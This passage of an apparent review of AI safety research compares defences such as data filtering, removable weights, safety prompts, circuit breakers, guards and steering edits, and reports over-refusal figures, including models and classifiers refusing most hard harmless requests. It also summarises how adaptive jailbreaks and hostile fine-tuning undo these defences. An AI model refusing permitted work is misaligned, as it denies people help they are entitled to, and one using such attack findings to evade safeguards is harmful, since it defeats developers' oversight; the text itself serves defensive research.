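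Distilling into a completely new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned one. If $\theta$ is its weights and $N$ random noise, the copy begins with

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as perfect data filtering did, with 60% to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

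Those results come from small models that had learned Korean or arithmetic. On Gemma 2 2B, an existing model, the method slowed the relearning of sensitive biology and hacking knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to too little distillation, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

### Collecting the knowledge in removable weights

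A filter can also miss dangerous documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed *selective gradient masking* to limit the damage. Before training begins, they reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, and after training they set that part to zero. If $g_k$ is the gradient for the weights they will keep, $g_r$ the gradient for the removable ones and $\eta$ the step size, each training step changes the two groups by

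$$(\Delta\theta_k,\Delta\theta_r)=-\eta\times\begin{cases}(0,\;g_r) & \text{for text labelled as unwanted,}\\(g_k,\;0) & \text{for text labelled as harmless,}\\(g_k,\;g_r) & \text{for unlabelled text.}\end{cases}$$

On text labelled as harmless, the model also runs with the removable weights at zero, so that it learns to work without them.

This method handles unlabelled text better than filtering, which lets the model learn from all the unwanted text the filter misses. Once the removable weights have begun to specialise in the unwanted subject, further text about it mostly changes those weights, even without a label. In a test with a bilingual model of 64 million weights, Spanish was the unwanted subject and a fifth of the Spanish text had no label. After the removable weights were deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although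 it had been trained on 144 million unlabelled ones.

Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any level of general ability, it had less of this knowledge than models trained on filtered data. General learning was about 5% to 6% less efficient.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds separate removable modules for several subjects and tests models of up to five billion weights. When half of the training data had no labels, the modular model's remaining ability on the removed subjects matched that of a normal model 60% of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data matched a normal model 85% of the way through. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally.

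A developer could use such a model internally with the modules in place and publish a copy without them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. The method moves the unwanted knowledge into blocks that the developer can delete.

### How much training brings the knowledge back

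The figure of 305 million tokens does not show how long filtering lasts in general. Two other experiments counted how many tokens on the removed subject an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medicine from models of up to one billion weights, and its counts are far lower than those of Shilov and colleagues.

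| Method | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million (on a filtered model) |
| Filtering documents | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | Not tested |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | Not tested | 2.09 million |

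Much of the gap probably comes from the target the attacker had to reach. The unfiltered Wikipedia model was trained on about 137 million tokens of the same kind of biology articles used in the test, so the filtered model had a lot to learn to match it. The unfiltered medical model was trained on web pages, but the attack and the test both used research papers, so some of the quick recovery may have come from learning how medical papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions instead, so their figure isn't comparable with either column.

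The last row of the table is the new method in *DETER*. Every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, the software takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical documents:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{medical}}(\theta).$$

This made recovery 20 times slower than filtering alone, with little effect on how well the model predicted general text. The benefit grew with model size. Recovery took 0.39 million tokens at 113 million weights and 2.09 million at one billion, while the number needed after filtering alone fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million.

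The larger the model, the more ignorant filtering seems to leave it at the start, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid only the medical words in each document and trained on the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computation. Roland and colleagues found that the effect of filtering grew with model size, up to five billion weights. However, none of these follow-ups trained a language model larger than the original 6.9-billion-weight model, and the figures in *DETER* suggest that models that start out more ignorant don't necessarily relearn more slowly.

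The cost of computing power is unlikely to stop an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Getting that data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, a harmless substitute for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect.

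For some subjects, though, the filtered data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without any viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which anyone can download, restored the lost ability for less than $80 in computing costs, even in the largest model. They conclude that filtering may need to be combined with control over the data or the models.

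### Which harms filtering can address

Filtering is better suited to preventing harms that depend on specialist knowledge. A model can write an insult or a threatening letter using only ordinary language, which no filter can remove. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not from developing general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

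Many dangerous subjects are also useful. Knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon overlaps with what a vaccine developer needs, so a filtered model is less useful to both. Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, so a company that hosts its own model could let trusted users add the missing material from a database. Filters also remove harmless text by mistake. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

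A model that knows nothing about a subject may still need to recognise questions about it in order to refuse them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model pretrained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the model pretrained on unfiltered data, and still answered ordinary ones. The model pretrained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

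Another limitation is that developers must decide what is dangerous before pretraining, the most expensive stage, and must train again to correct a mistake in the filter. Someone who starts from an existing model cannot filter the data it was trained on.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to a Reuters report relayed in InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). But Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. The model therefore probably kept whatever the base had learned about hacking in its original pretraining.

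## Experiments that compare several levels

Most of the evidence comes from papers that each study one level, with their own models, attacks and judges. A few experiments test several levels under one protocol, but none covers all five. Even a shared protocol may not settle the ranking. Alfarra and colleagues compared soft prompts, LoRA and steering and ranked soft prompts ahead of LoRA, while Chen and colleagues mostly found the reverse.

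### System prompts against safety training

A student on a Harvard course in AI safety tested whether instructions can replace safety training. The student wrote three system prompts (a few sentences, eight principles and thirty lines of rules) and tried them in every combination on an 8-billion-parameter model that was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had little safety training. The student compared the results with those of RealSafe-R1-8B, a related model that other researchers had trained to refuse harmful requests.

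With suitable prompts, the first model's refusal rate on toxic requests came within 5% of RealSafe's. It also refused about half as many of the hardest harmless requests, and between a fifth and a tenth as many of the easier borderline ones. But RealSafe was easy to beat on this measure, because it refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless requests. More careful safety training might have produced a better model than either.

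Both models received the same requests and prompts, but one was built on Qwen 3 and the other on Llama 3.1. Each configuration ran only three times, and over-refusal varied widely between runs. A limit on answer length often cut the DeepSeek model off before it reached an answer, so the capability scores can't be compared. The experiment also used no adversarial prompts, so it measured how well each method makes a model refuse, not how easily an attacker could bypass either method.

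Xu and colleagues tested *Self-Reminder*, which adds a safety reminder to the system prompt, and circuit breakers, which change the weights through training. They also tested two defences that only monitor the model. *Hidden State Guard* is a classifier that reads the activations a prompt produces, and Llama Guard is a separate model that screens text. They applied each defence on its own and ran 13 attacks with 200 harmful goals on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, allowing up to 20 turns per attempt.

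They measured each defence by the relative fall in attack success rate (ASR), from $\alpha$ without the defence to $\alpha_d$ with it:

$$\nu=\frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}.$$

The table gives the average of $\nu$ over the 13 attacks, then its value for *ActorBreaker*, an attack that spreads a request over several turns.

| Defence | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, average | ActorBreaker, Mistral and Llama | Added delay |
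|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 31% | 91% | 15%, 62% | 1.4 s |
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% | 63%, 24% | 0.2 s |
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 32%, 46% | 3.2 s |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 21%, 52% | 0.8 s |

Which of the two levels works better depends on the model. On Mistral, circuit breakers did better than the reminder against all 13 attacks. On Llama, the reminder did better against 11, tied on one and did worse against one. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to Mistral's weaker safety training. Zhou and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the weak results of RPO, their optimised safety string, on Vicuna.

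The test excluded attackers who can write the opening of the model's reply. That probably hurt circuit breakers in the comparison, because Zou and colleagues found them far better than a safety prompt against this kind of attack. Hidden State Guard looks strongest, but none of the attacks tried to disguise the activations it reads, and Xu and colleagues call for tests that do. The guard was also weak against one attack that translates requests, preventing only 20% of its successes on Mistral and 49% on Llama.

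Most of the defences barely affected accuracy on mathematics and logic, but circuit breakers lowered it slightly. The study did not measure over-refusal or test soft prompts, attention changes or steering.

### How much the attack and the judge matter

The other large comparison, by Hong and colleagues, compares safety prompts with filters and detectors but doesn't test any trained or steered models. Its main result for the prompt level is that the safety prompt RPO raised the average attack success rate from 37.9% to 41.2% across 20 attacks on five open-weight models.

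The average combines large effects in both directions. RPO cut the success rates of two attacks by 36.2 percentage points each and raised those of four others by 14.6 to 25.5 points. Even with undisguised harmful requests, adding the string turned a safe answer into a harmful one 19.5% of the time. It also lowered success at following checkable instructions by 7.2 points.

PrimeGuard, which routes each request according to its apparent intent and risk, did much better. It reduced the ASR to 6.9%, but also lowered scores by 9.9 points on checkable instructions and 4.0 points on multiple-choice questions. GradSafe, which detects suspicious patterns in the model's gradients, barely lowered the score on checkable instructions but reduced the ASR by only 1.3 points.

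These differences are hard to interpret without knowing how the attacks were run and scored. When a second judge scored the same answers, RPO appeared to lower the attack success rate by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Some attacks use a helper model to write the prompt, and replacing the helper in one of them raised its success rate on Qwen 3 8B from 27% to 61%. This change is larger than many of the differences between levels, so two papers that report the same attack may have run versions of very different strength.

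Attack budgets also varied widely. Hong and colleagues' text attacks averaged about one to four recorded model calls per request, and those that needed the weights averaged 59. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, attacks used from about 900 to 444,000 tokens per goal. Some defences may fail only under a longer attack, as in Deep and colleagues' test.

### A ban on one word

In an older experiment, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tried to stop three seven-billion-parameter models from writing the word "purple", against an attacker who knew about each defence. Real safety rules are vague, so a defence may fail because its makers trained it on a poor definition of harm. A ban on one word is unambiguous, so any failure must lie in how the defence enforces it.

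The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make, and kept 285 for testing. They then fine-tuned each model with DPO to prefer answers without the word. The next defence added *adversarial training*, in which the model is also trained on questions that contain attack strings. Three further defences acted on the fine-tuned model's input: one added four examples of refusals, one paraphrased the question, and one rejected text that looked statistically unusual.

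The table gives the share of answers that contained the word, as a range over the three models. The attacker knew the weights.

| Defence | Ordinary questions | Strings made for the fine-tuned model | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% to 89% | | |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | At least 96% | |
| Adversarial training | 0% to 1% | 0% | 91% to 100% |
| Fine-tuning and example refusals | 0% | 0% to 100% | 93% to 100% |
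| Fine-tuning and paraphrasing | 0% | 0% to 0.4% | 63% to 90% |
| Fine-tuning and screening for unusual text | 0% | 0% | 76% to 100% |

Defences in the prompt and in the weights both failed once the attacker took them into account. This doesn't show which level is harder to bypass, because every prompt defence was tested on a fine-tuned model. The models date from 2023, but Nasr and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with real harmful requests and newer models.

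Training did make the attacker work harder. On one model, the search for a working string took more than five times as many steps after fine-tuning as before, and 23 times as many after adversarial training. That could matter against attackers with little time or computing power.

Kim and colleagues did not measure usefulness, and discarded a model only if its answers had obviously degenerated. They argue that this makes the failures more striking, because the defences failed even with no penalty for making the model less capable. The experiment did not test soft prompts, attention interventions or steering.

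One defence, a filter that searches the finished answer for "purple", enforced the ban perfectly. Filters for real harms are much less exact. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier to filter Llama 2's answers to harmless reading-comprehension questions, it blocked 64.3% of them.

### Steering, weight edits and fine-tuning

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison for steering. It turns a steering vector into small weight edits, each confined to one attention head or one neuron. The method first collects a model's answers to harmful requests, separates refusals from compliant answers, and takes the difference between the two groups' mean activations at each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs.

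Let $v_i$ be the resulting direction at component $i$, $W_i$ the matrix through which the component writes to the residual stream, and $\mu_i$ its average input. The component's score is the cosine of the angle between its average output and the refusal direction:

$$g_i=\cos(v_i,\;W_i\mu_i).$$

A positive score means that the component supports refusal, and a negative one that it works against it. The strength of the edit is

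$$\lambda_i=\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i|-\rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\rho$ limits the total amount of editing and $\alpha$ controls how many components stay untouched. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.4$, a component that scores 0.5 gets a strength of 1, one that scores −0.35 gets −0.5, and one that scores 0.1 gets no edit. The change to the weights is then

$$\Delta W_i=\lambda_i\,\hat v_i\,\frac{\hat v_i^\top W_i}{\lVert W_i^\top \hat v_i\rVert},$$

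with $\hat v_i$ as $v_i$ scaled to length 1.

This is the stored form of amplification, except that each component has its own strength and some strengths are negative. Because software could make the same change while the model runs, any advantage over ordinary steering must come from the choice of components and strengths.

Sun and colleagues tested it with two attacks, an optimised string of tokens and a language model trained to write such strings. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. *ITI* steers selected attention heads, and *AUSteer* scales single units in the attention or feed-forward blocks. *AlphaEdit*, designed to correct facts, edits one feed-forward layer. "Accuracy" is the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and common sense.

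| Intervention | Refused, optimised string | Refused, trained attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 29.8% | 35.5% |
| ITI, balanced setting | 81.6% | 59.4% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | 83.9% | 70.6% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, most refusals | 81.9% | 93.0% | 16.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.6% | 30.9% | 35.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 95.1% | 81.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit offers the best trade-off here, though it reduced the model's accuracy by about a fifth. It had a smaller effect on harmless requests, raising the refusal rate on OR-Bench's hardest ones from 60.1% to 66.4%. At about the same level of over-refusal, Steer2Edit refused 88.1% of attacks on average, while ordinary steering refused only 60.5%.

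The loss of accuracy varied greatly between models. On Llama 2 70B, Steer2Edit raised the average refusal rate from 66.6% to 97.0%, but accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. On the newer Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, it raised the refusal rate from 73.9% to 98.2%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Without Steer2Edit, both models already refused at least 98% of requests with the optimised string, so nearly all of the gain came from refusing more of the trained attacker's requests.

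In the same experiment, editing attention heads alone produced most of the improvement in refusals, while editing only feed-forward neurons produced less and often harmed the model's ability sooner. SafeSeek looked for components whose removal ends refusal and identified neurons instead. The findings may differ because those components need not be the ones whose amplification strengthens refusal, and because the two papers used different models.

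Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the same refusals they had used to derive the steering vectors. Full fine-tuning increased refusals, but the models also refused harmless requests and became less capable, especially Mistral 7B. Rank-1 LoRA had almost no effect, but in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments it worked about as well as any higher rank.

The training data probably explains the difference. Sun and colleagues used the same small dataset for every method, and it contained only refusals. A developer would normally add harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model learned when not to refuse. The experiment therefore compares how well each method uses a few examples, which favours methods that only need an average. It is weaker evidence of what fine-tuning can do with a proper dataset. Sun and colleagues also did not test safety prompts, soft prompts or a fine-tuning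 attack.

### Text attacks and tampering on the same models

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) kept the level of the intervention constant and varied the attack, which helps show whether a model that resists one kind of attack will resist others. The researchers used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn sensitive biology, with the same source of training text for each, and saved eight versions per method as training progressed. They also included one published model, for a total of 65. Each model faced five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with activations or weights.

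They ranked the methods before any attack by an unlearning score. If $B$ is accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions, $U$ a weighted average of three tests of general ability, and 0.25 the accuracy expected from guessing, the score is

$$S=\frac{(B_{\text{before}}-B_{\text{after}})-(U_{\text{before}}-U_{\text{after}})}{B_{\text{before}}-0.25}.$$

Circuit breakers came first, with a score of 0.96. They lowered biology accuracy by 0.44, from 0.70 to 0.26, and general ability by about 0.01, so the score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45.

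The table shows biology accuracy for the best-scoring version of each of four methods, before attack and after the most effective attack of each kind. *ELM* is another unlearning method.

| Method | Before attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
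| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Resistance to text attacks was a poor predictor of resistance to tampering. The best text attack recovered 2 points against circuit breakers, while tampering recovered 40. Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering and could undo the unlearning methods within 16 steps. TAR was the most resistant method, but its conversation score shows that the model had lost most of its general ability.

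Resistance to fine-tuning predicted resistance to text attacks better than the reverse. Across the 65 models, those more vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks, and fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than the best text attack did. Che and colleagues therefore suggest that developers of closed models use fine-tuning as a stress test, since a model that withstands it will probably withstand text attacks that nobody has invented yet. The tampering attacks also took less computing than the best text attacks.

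The results of the 11 attacks overlapped considerably. Che and colleagues analysed how much each attack recovered from each model and found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. The first pattern mainly separated hostile fine-tuning from the other attacks. The effects of fine-tuning on harmless text were closer to those of some text attacks than to those of hostile fine-tuning. A developer may therefore learn nearly as much from a short set of varied attacks as from a long one, provided that the short set includes hostile fine-tuning.

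Two features of the study weaken the case for using fine-tuning as a proxy. First, the 65 models are mostly snapshots of eight training runs, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent results. Second, the text attacks were single messages designed to work on any question. They didn't include the long conversations or repeated adaptation that have broken other defences. The study also didn't test whether the same prediction holds for a safety prompt, a soft prompt or a steering vector, because all its interventions changed the weights.
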